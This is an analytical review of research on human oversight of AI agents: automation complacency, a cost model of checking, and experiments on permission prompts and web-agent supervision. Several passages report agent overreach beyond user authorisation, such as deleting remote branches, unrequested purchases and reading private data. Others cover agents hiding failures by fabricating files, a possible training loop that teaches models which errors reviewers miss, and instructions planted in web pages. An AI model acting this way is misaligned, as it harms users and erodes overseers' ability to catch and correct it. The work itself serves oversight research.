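In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and objects to the whole approach. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. He adds that requiring ineffective oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

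Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, argues that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about an AI system once someone is watching it.

Green wrote about governments, but his second step also applies to consumer agents. If Gemini missed a baggage fee hidden in a collapsed panel, Google would presumably hold the traveller to Oslo responsible, even though being made the supervisor would not help the traveller see the fee.

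Defenders of oversight duties can accept that human oversight does not always work. While the AI Act was being drafted, a European Parliament opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment, and that putting a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case. The opinion still concluded that high-risk systems need safety by design and meaningful oversight by trained people. On this view, ineffective oversight is a reason to demand better oversight. Article 14 of the Act supports this view because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a company cannot meet that requirement just by putting an employee in front of a screen.

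The reply is persuasive only if someone checks whether the oversight works. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, and to submit both to public review before adoption. Article 14 doesn't require comparable evidence. It neither sets a share of errors that overseers must catch nor requires testing them on known errors. If the coming standards include such tests, a regulator could reject a system that people fail to supervise, and Green's objection would be much weaker. If the standards require only warnings, training records and a stop button, a company could comply while its overseers missed most of the system's mistakes.

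## Why people stop checking systems that usually work

The longer a system goes without failing, the less closely people check it, and any test of human oversight will run into this problem. Psychologists studied it in pilots and plant operators decades before AI agents existed. People check less partly because their attention lapses and partly because they reasonably decide to spend their time on other things.

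### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the normal process and a human operator stood by. She pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice the operator has to notice when something goes wrong and then take over, and automation makes people worse at both.

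Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has only been monitoring must work it out during the emergency.

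Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. A classic remedy was to have operators log the readings, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also click an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

Her most serious objection is that the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does, so the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A programmer reading a coding agent's summary of changes to 40 files is in much the same position.

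Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Airlines can train pilots in simulators, but someone who books flights with a browser agent is unlikely to practice handling its failures.

Her paper argues from examples and earlier studies and contains no new experiment. The half-hour limit applies to continuous watching, so it may not hold for a user who answers a prompt every few minutes. Her point about practice applies more readily to such a user, since it depends only on the person no longer doing the work.

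### How trust outgrows reliability

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They add that trust can be too general. For example, if an agent is excellent at finding flights but poor at reading fare conditions, a user with one overall level of trust in it will probably trust it too much on fare conditions.

Trust can start high before the user has seen the system do anything. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who read a description of a system's purpose trusted it from the start. Trust then depends mainly on experience. People usually have to rely on a system to see how well it works, and each success increases their trust. They then monitor the system less, so they may miss occasional faults, and their trust keeps growing.

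A visible failure can interrupt the drift away from checking. Trust falls after a fault and recovers only gradually, and a small fault with unpredictable results can damage it more than a large but constant one. Silent errors are more dangerous for calibration because they do harm without lowering trust.

Users of current AI tools describe the same pattern. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked the system's work at first, but stopped once they knew it was "doing a good job". Another started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Twelve interviews can't show how common this is, and they rely on people remembering times when they weren't paying attention.

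### Attention and losing track

People can also miss errors without trusting the system very much. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention away from the automated one. They may also look at information that contradicts the machine without taking it in.

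Lee and See describe several of the experiments behind this view. People who monitored a highly reliable system while doing other tasks often missed its failures, but when monitoring was the only task in an experiment, they caught nearly all of them. Researchers repeated the multitasking experiment with experienced pilots, and then with rarer faults, and found the same pattern. In another experiment, participants who took monitoring back from the automation for ten minutes detected failures substantially better afterwards.

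In one study, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%, so gullibility doesn't explain these results well. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Their conclusion weakens the case for the part of the EU AI Act that relies on overseers being aware of their own bias.

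Constant monitoring is also a problem for anyone selling agents. A user who does nothing but watch an agent book a flight will probably catch more of its mistakes, but could have used that time to book the flight themselves.

Even full attention may not be enough. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied situation awareness, which is perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through the problem to passively receiving the answer. If this is right, a user who watches an agent's every click may still understand a booking less well than one who chose the flight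 themselves.

The consequences can be severe when a person misunderstands what the automation is doing. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which the autopilot would then have followed.

### What 18 experiments found

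Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested these ideas in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on tasks from areas such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked each experiment's designs by how much of the work they automated, then checked whether people's results followed the same order. A correlation of +1 means that results consistently rose with automation, and −1 means that they consistently fell.

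| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped in routine use and hurt when people had to take over. The routine benefit is the firmest result. The correlation for workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and the one for situation awareness barely reached it. Five experiments found that awareness fell, four found no effect and two found that it rose. One of those two was Endsley's own later experiment with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

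The trade-off was much steeper in experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that an agent that lists ten flights would be safer to supervise than one that picks a flight and asks for approval. It also favours the consultant role, in which the user still makes some of the choices, over the approver role. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, so the result is promising but tentative.

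The meta-analysis is also limited because most participants were students and few of the original papers reported effect sizes. It therefore used rankings, which show the direction of the effects better than their size. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not.

The biggest difficulty in applying findings on automation breakdowns to AI agents is that agents often fail differently. To measure performance after a breakdown, researchers stopped the automation completely and had people do the job by hand. A browser agent that buys the wrong ticket doesn't stop, so its user has to notice the mistake before taking over. The findings are good evidence about how people recover from failures, but only indirect evidence about whether they spot errors.

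### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, so an unchecked action is not always a lapse, though these theories can make it look like one. In one early experiment that Bainbridge mentions, performance was worse with computer help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

A simple cost model helps to separate sensible reliance from over-trust. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that a check catches a harmful action, *L* the loss that catching it prevents, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, a check saves *p × d × L*, so it pays when

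*p × d × L > c*

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is harmful and people catch 13.6% of harmful actions, a rate taken from an experiment on approving an agent's actions. If each check takes ten seconds, a user would make about 7,350 checks, taking more than 20 hours, for each harmful action they caught. At $60 an hour, that time is worth about $1,225, so checking pays only if a harmful action would cost more than this.

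| Illustrative case | Harmful actions | Share caught | Loss above which a ten-second check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | $1,225 |
| A tired user catches half as many | 1 in 1,000 | 6.8% | $2,451 |
| Harmful actions are ten times rarer | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | $12,255 |
| Rarer harm and a tired user | 1 in 10,000 | 6.8% | $24,510 |
| The agent asks only about risky actions | 1 in 50 | 13.6% | $61 |

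Fatigue makes checking less worthwhile. If a tired user catches half as many harmful actions, each ten-second check prevents half as much loss. A user who realises this has good reason to check even less.

Rarer errors raise the threshold and probably also lower the share of errors that people catch. If the vigilance research applies, attention fails during long runs of harmless requests, so the fourth row may be more realistic than the third. A more reliable agent makes its user a weaker backup, but it is still better overall because it causes fewer losses even when nobody checks.

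The last row shows why designers want to ask for human approval less often. If the agent could flag a small set of actions where one in 50 was harmful, checking each one would be worth the cost whenever a harmful action would cause a loss above $61. This only works if the software that flags those actions rarely misses a harmful one.

By this model, missing an error doesn't prove that someone trusted the system too much. Lee and See discuss a similar idea from Neville Moray, that operators who sometimes look away may be following an optimal pattern that balances the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described something like this, checking more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the AI succeed repeatedly.

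A person over-trusts a system when they skip a worthwhile check because they think the system is more reliable than it is. On the Oslo trip, suppose the agent gets the baggage wrong in one booking out of ten, and each mistake costs the traveller $60. A two-minute look at the checkout page costs $2 and catches half of these mistakes. The check saves $3 on average, so it is worth doing. A traveller who believes the agent makes this mistake once in 1,000 bookings would value the same check at three cents and skip it, which is over-trust. Letting the agent open a page of train times without checking is probably sensible.

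### Where the cost model fails

Users rarely know how often an agent's actions are harmful (*p*), and experience is a poor way to learn it. Even after 100 harmless actions in a row, the true rate could be almost 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

They also learn only about the errors that are discovered. If the user who catches 13.6% of harmful actions never learned of the rest, they would see one harmful action in about 7,350 instead of one in 1,000. Using that rate in the formula, they would conclude that checking pays only for losses above about $9,000. Lee and See describe the same loop, in which poor monitoring makes a system look better than it is.

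People may also not know *d*. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a programming experiment on 36 people, who were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Users who overestimate how well they check will feel safe even after a nearly useless check.

The loss is just as hard to estimate. Deleting a folder might do no harm or destroy a week's work, depending on whether there is a backup. And the person who decides whether to check may not bear the loss. Suppose a coding agent could cause $10,000 of damage to a shared database, of which $1,000 would fall on its user. With the starting numbers, the check is worthwhile for everyone together but not for the user alone. An employer could correct this by making time for checks, but a stranger whose data the agent leaks has no such influence.

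The formula also treats *p* as fixed, which is wrong if someone is attacking the agent. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can choose requests that look routine, or wait until the user has stopped reading.

Finally, the model treats each check as a separate decision and leaves out what people learn by checking. Reading an agent's code keeps a programmer familiar with the project, even when the code is fine. As in Bainbridge's irony, a programmer who has skipped hundreds of reviews may no longer be able to do a useful one, even if skipping any one of them was sensible.

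### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents cause this kind of decline, and sums up the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that agents need supervision while working, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance and reviewing only the final output misses some errors. But an agent's plans, reasoning and tool calls arrive faster than anyone can read them, and users have their own work to do. So people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. With continued use, they do less of the underlying work and lose the skills they would need to judge it.

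Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by measures such as how rarely users object. An alert user might reject a weak plan that a tired user approves because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, even if no developer intends it. Users can more easily approve these without thinking, so the next round of approvals is worse. A model might also learn which failures users tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting sources.

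Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The difference between searching and acting is real, but their evidence that people fail to adapt is thin. It includes self-reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows what happens to someone who supervises agents for several years.

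Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger answer to the second objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Explanations can be wrong, and people may accept them without reading closely. A clearer screen also won't help a reviewer who has worked too long or doesn't know the subject. Mitchell and colleagues do want better tools, but they also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff and stop rewarding people for approving as much as possible.

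The third objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences won't produce such agents if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. If agents became much more reliable, the first part of this reply would be weaker, though according to the cost model, human checks would then also matter less.

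The early steps of the argument have the best support. Decades of experiments show that people monitor reliable systems poorly when they have other things to do, and that more automation tends to make it harder for them to take over. It is reasonable to apply these findings to AI agents, although most of the older experiments involved simpler machines.

The slogan overstates the evidence because it combines two kinds of decline. Supervising can itself tire people, and a break may be enough to fix that. Skills fade because people stop doing the work. Someone who reviews an agent's code in the morning and programs without it in the afternoon might get tired but keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend breaks for fatigue and regular unaided work for skill.

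The feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential", is the least supported step in their argument. They rely partly on research into sycophancy, in which users preferred and trusted models that validated them more than human judges did. This shows that people can reward behaviour that weakens their judgment, but not that clicks on permission prompts have made any agent harder to supervise. For that to happen, developers would have to train on those approvals without correcting for careless ones, and the effect would have to survive other training signals, such as whether the code works. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI models. They count this as a further reason not to rely on human feedback as a corrective, but it would also weaken a loop that depends on human approval.

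Under one of their proposed remedies, an employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. The count would give a direct estimate of *d*, the missing quantity in the cost model. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about each planted error right after their decision might prevent this loss of trust.

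Planted errors could also test the feedback loop. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then plant the same errors in both copies' plans and give the plans to a new group of reviewers. If the loop is real, the new group should catch fewer of the errors in plans from the copy trained on tired reviewers' approvals.

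## Experiments on approving or blocking an agent's actions

The most direct way to measure how well people supervise an agent is to plant bad requests among its permission prompts and count the refusals. Anthropic did this with a coding agent in August 2026. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) did the same that month with everyday tasks such as email and travel. People who decided on each action themselves blocked 13.6% of the bad requests in Anthropic's trial and 59.6% in Yan's experiment. The conditions differed in so many ways that neither figure generalizes to people as a whole.

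### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing dangerous, because only the text on the screen had changed.

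The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

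These results suggest that a person adds little as a backup for automated review. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If every command had needed approval from both, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who sees only the few commands that an automated reviewer is unsure about might do better, but Anthropic did not report a test of this.

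Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

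Fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A similar decline may occur over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that 400 repeat reviewers of agent-written code approved more and commented less as they gained experience, though the code may also have improved.

### Limits of the trial

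With 1,053 testers, chance explains little of the result. The setting is a bigger concern. Testers who approved a destructive command in a throwaway environment lost nothing, and they may have assumed that the researchers would not let an agent do real damage. Programmers whose own work is at risk have more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. So 13.6% could be too low or too high for programmers at work.

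Testing each person with one planted command gives a good estimate of the average detection rate but doesn't show how individuals differ. The average would be the same whether one tester in seven read every prompt or every tester read one prompt in seven. An employer could choose better reviewers if only some people are careless, but if everyone skips most prompts, it would make more sense to send fewer.

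The planted command was probably also easier to judge than many real mistakes. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" and Claude tried to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. In March, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. This error is less likely when a command is clearly dangerous.

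A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the testers or the automated reviewer in the trial. The March figures are reassuring, since the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work, but Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then.

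Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made automated review the default. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands or make clear who the participants were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text but "paid developers" in its chart.

A modest bias could hardly produce a gap of 75 percentage points, so the automated reviewer is probably better than an inattentive person at stopping obviously dangerous commands. The trial is weaker evidence about attentive people, because few testers seem to have been attentive. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

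### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan studied overreach, meaning actions outside what the user asked for or authorised. The participants were 113 people in the US who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox, through an airport trip, to tidying up in the evening. The day's tasks required 11 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Every request described the action in plain language.

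Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, used by 44 people, a model reviewed the actions in advance, let some through and sent the rest to the user. In the third, 35 people set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

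| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

After statistical adjustment, rules set in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

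People who had to approve or block each action let 94.1% of the required actions through, so they did not reach 59.6% by blocking everything.

Yan's automated reviewer could not block an action. It could only allow it or send it to the user, and it sent all seven overreach actions to the user. The 53.9% is therefore a second measurement of human judgment, so the table does not show that people can match an automated reviewer.

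The model itself distinguished overreach from required actions well. Besides the seven overreach actions, it sent users only three required ones (binning a promotional email, booking a $35 airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary). If it had blocked all ten instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also those three useful actions. Users who had the final say approved 46% of the overreach. So Yan's result does not contradict Anthropic's finding that a reviewer that can block actions stops more than people do.

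### Why advance rules blocked less

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to automatic approval. An "ask" rule doesn't settle a decision in advance, so most decisions came back to participants during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

That doesn't explain why people who had set rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40.3% for people who decided on every action. They also approved each of the seven overreach actions more often. Part of the gap could be a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so those refusals weren't counted. But "never" rules blocked only 31 overreach actions, and counting all of them as refusals would still leave the approval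 rate at about 58%.

Yan's data can't explain the rest. Setting rules may have made people feel that the assistant was already under control, though participants reported a similarly high sense of control in all three designs.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for people who didn't know what the assistant would do, since a "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. This doesn't explain people's choices about private information as well. Both actions in that category were overreach, and a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose that rule.

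Some people also went against their earlier preferences. Before the day began, everyone had answered questions about what an assistant should do on its own. In 56 cases, someone later received a prompt about a kind of action for which they had answered "never", and they approved it in 24 of those cases. Yan suggests that software could help by proposing narrower rules, such as automatically approving messages to one particular person after the user has approved several.

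Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about rules. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, but later recruited extra participants only for the advance rules. The shortfalls were slightly larger without these participants, so they did not create the result. The measure of overreach is a more serious limitation. Among the people who approved each action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Many of them were probably happy with the call. People who approved each action blocked about 68% of the other overreach.

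### Why people caught 14% in one study and 60% in the other

In the earlier cost model, raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 59.6% would lower the break-even loss for a ten-second check from $1,225 to about $280. The two studies differed in at least five ways that could have affected the catch rate.

| | Anthropic's trial | Yan's experiment, approving each action |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers in a coding study | 34 people from outside the software industry |
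| Bad requests | 1 per session | 7 of 18 |
| What made a request bad | It was clearly dangerous | Nobody had asked for it |
| What people knew | Someone was evaluating them, but not on what | Their job was to decide on the assistant's actions |
| Length | 50 or more prompts in some sessions | 18 prompts |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Session length explains little of the gap, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, far below 59.6%.

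The instructions could explain much more of the difference. Yan told participants that making decisions was their job, "like supervising a new assistant". Participants had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant may do, some of which described an assistant making purchases, posting publicly or reading private messages without being asked. The simulated assistant then tried to do all three. The questions may have shown participants what to look for, a hint that Anthropic's testers did not have.

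Yan's participants also only had to decide on requests, whereas Anthropic's testers received theirs during a coding session. If the testers were concentrating on the code, divided attention alone might explain much of the difference, as it did in the older automation experiments.

Yan's participants read requests written as sentences, such as "Read your private messages". A line of code with the same effect would take more expertise and effort to understand. This could explain why the results are the opposite of what the participants' backgrounds suggest, since people recruited for a coding study should be better at judging commands than the general public. Nobody has given the same requests to both groups.

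### What the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the wording of a prompt matters, because it varied the wording directly. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a user who reads only that request can't tell that sending the report would break the instruction.

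Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
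| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

When people had more information, they approved far fewer unsafe actions and slightly fewer harmless ones. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. The rate of unsafe approvals was an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised version than with the full log, but with only 20 people per design, the data are also compatible with no effect.

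The fuller prompts took about twice as long as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly 28 minutes, and a user facing that many may well stop reading them. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a confident but wrong summary could encourage automation bias, and they want a further study of whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries. The concern is reasonable, because Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent misled them.

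Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe. With the short description, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, a smaller share than in Yan's experiment, where bad requests were less common. So a high share of bad requests does not guarantee a high catch rate.

### Whether rare bad requests are easier to miss

Rarity is still one of the most plausible explanations for Anthropic's low figure, because people in other fields miss more of what they seldom see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of those, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. As cancerous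 cells became more common, students missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. This suggests that people who rarely see a target become more inclined to say it is absent, which for a permission prompt would mean being more inclined to approve.

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, concluded that a low share of phishing messages and a heavy load of email can each affect how people classify messages. Sorting email is closer to approving an agent's actions than looking at cells is. But people who sort email or look at cells know that their task is to find the bad items, while a programmer who uses a coding agent is mainly trying to get the code written.

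Yan's data weakly suggest that people refuse more bad requests after they have seen one. In both orders that Yan used, the first overreach action was the call to the airport, and only 4 of the 34 people asked to approve each action (11.8%) refused it. That rate is close to the one in Anthropic's trial, where the only dangerous command was also the first one people saw. Between 65% and 79% of the same 34 people refused each of the later overreach actions. They may have become suspicious after the call, but the call was also the mildest of the seven overreach actions, and Yan never placed it later in the day.

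The comparison between Yan's designs does not support the rarity explanation. Overreach made up 7 of 10 prompts for people with automated review and 7 of 18 for people who approved each action, yet the group with automated review refused slightly less of it. Rarity might matter only when bad requests are very uncommon, as they probably are in everyday use, but they were far more common than that in both of Yan's groups.

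A direct test would give everyone the same prompts and instructions and vary only the share of bad requests, and Hossain and colleagues call for such studies. They would need many participants, because someone who sees one bad request in a long session provides one data point, while each of Yan's participants provided seven. Also varying the instructions would show whether a warning about what to look for can make up for bad requests being rare.

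If rarity is the cause, there are at least two possible remedies. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, some of which are test items with known answers and immediate feedback. When they raised the share of cancerous cells among the test items from 20% to 50%, but kept it at 20% among the ordinary images, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose could have the same effect on an agent's users, though users might then also refuse harmless requests more often.

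The other remedy is to let people change their answers. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer of these targets if they can correct themselves. For agents, Yan proposes a short countdown before a reversible action, during which the user can cancel it. This might help someone who clicked too quickly and realised it a second later, but probably not someone who never read the prompt.

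## Experiments on supervising web tasks and checking finished work

Permission prompts cover only some of an agent's mistakes. On the trip to Oslo, every click could be harmless and the ticket could still be wrong, so the traveller has to judge the whole task, either while the agent works or after it has finished. In experiments on this kind of supervision, people usually looked at the agent's work and often felt sure of their verdict, but they missed many errors. Some displays helped them find more errors, while others mainly made them more confident. All but one of these experiments had 12 to 36 participants, so the percentages are rough.

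### Small errors in everyday web tasks

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft browser agent designed for close supervision. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. The agent lists each step in text beside a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots.

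In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once. They could correct the agent and try again, so the results below measure how well each person and the agent did together.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart | 9 | 1 | An item was missing from the cart |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll down to the relevant recipes |
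| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated a youth price it could not find |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

The aquarium errors were harder to see because the answer was a plausible sum of money. Six people received a figure based on an invented youth price. Three noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official site and decided to trust it anyway.

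These counts don't give a detection rate, since a person can notice an error and still fail to fix it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also chose tasks on which the agent sometimes failed and had people run them in parallel to encourage multitasking. But many people would probably multitask while using such an agent, since most participants wanted to leave it running while they did something else.

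### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

"Dark patterns" are website designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box for data sharing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants did the tasks on eight sites alone and supervised Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, on the other eight. About 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could change a result by about nine percentage points.

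Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it at work, with its plan shown in text alongside. They could pause the video. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. Of the other six, the share of people who avoided the manipulation stayed at 100% in four and fell in two. Averaged over all 16 tasks, that share rose from 72% to about 85%.

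The baseline matters even more, because these figures compare people supervising Operator with people working alone and leave out how Operator did without a supervisor. In an earlier phase, the researchers ran Operator on the same 16 sites, and it avoided 11 of the manipulations unaided and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five.

| Design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising | Operator without a supervisor |
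|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 90% | 98% | Avoided all 11 |

The five sites where Operator asked for confirmation are also the five where supervised runs went wrong most often. Much of the benefit of supervision may therefore have come from the agent, and much of the remaining failure from people who let it continue when it asked. The comparison spans two phases, with only one recorded outcome per site for Operator alone, and Operator's requests may not have pointed out the manipulation. Still, the result counts against relying on people to approve an agent's actions.

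The measure also favours cautious supervisors. Participants often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided a manipulation they had not noticed. Someone who stopped every task would have avoided all 16 manipulations without completing any purchases.

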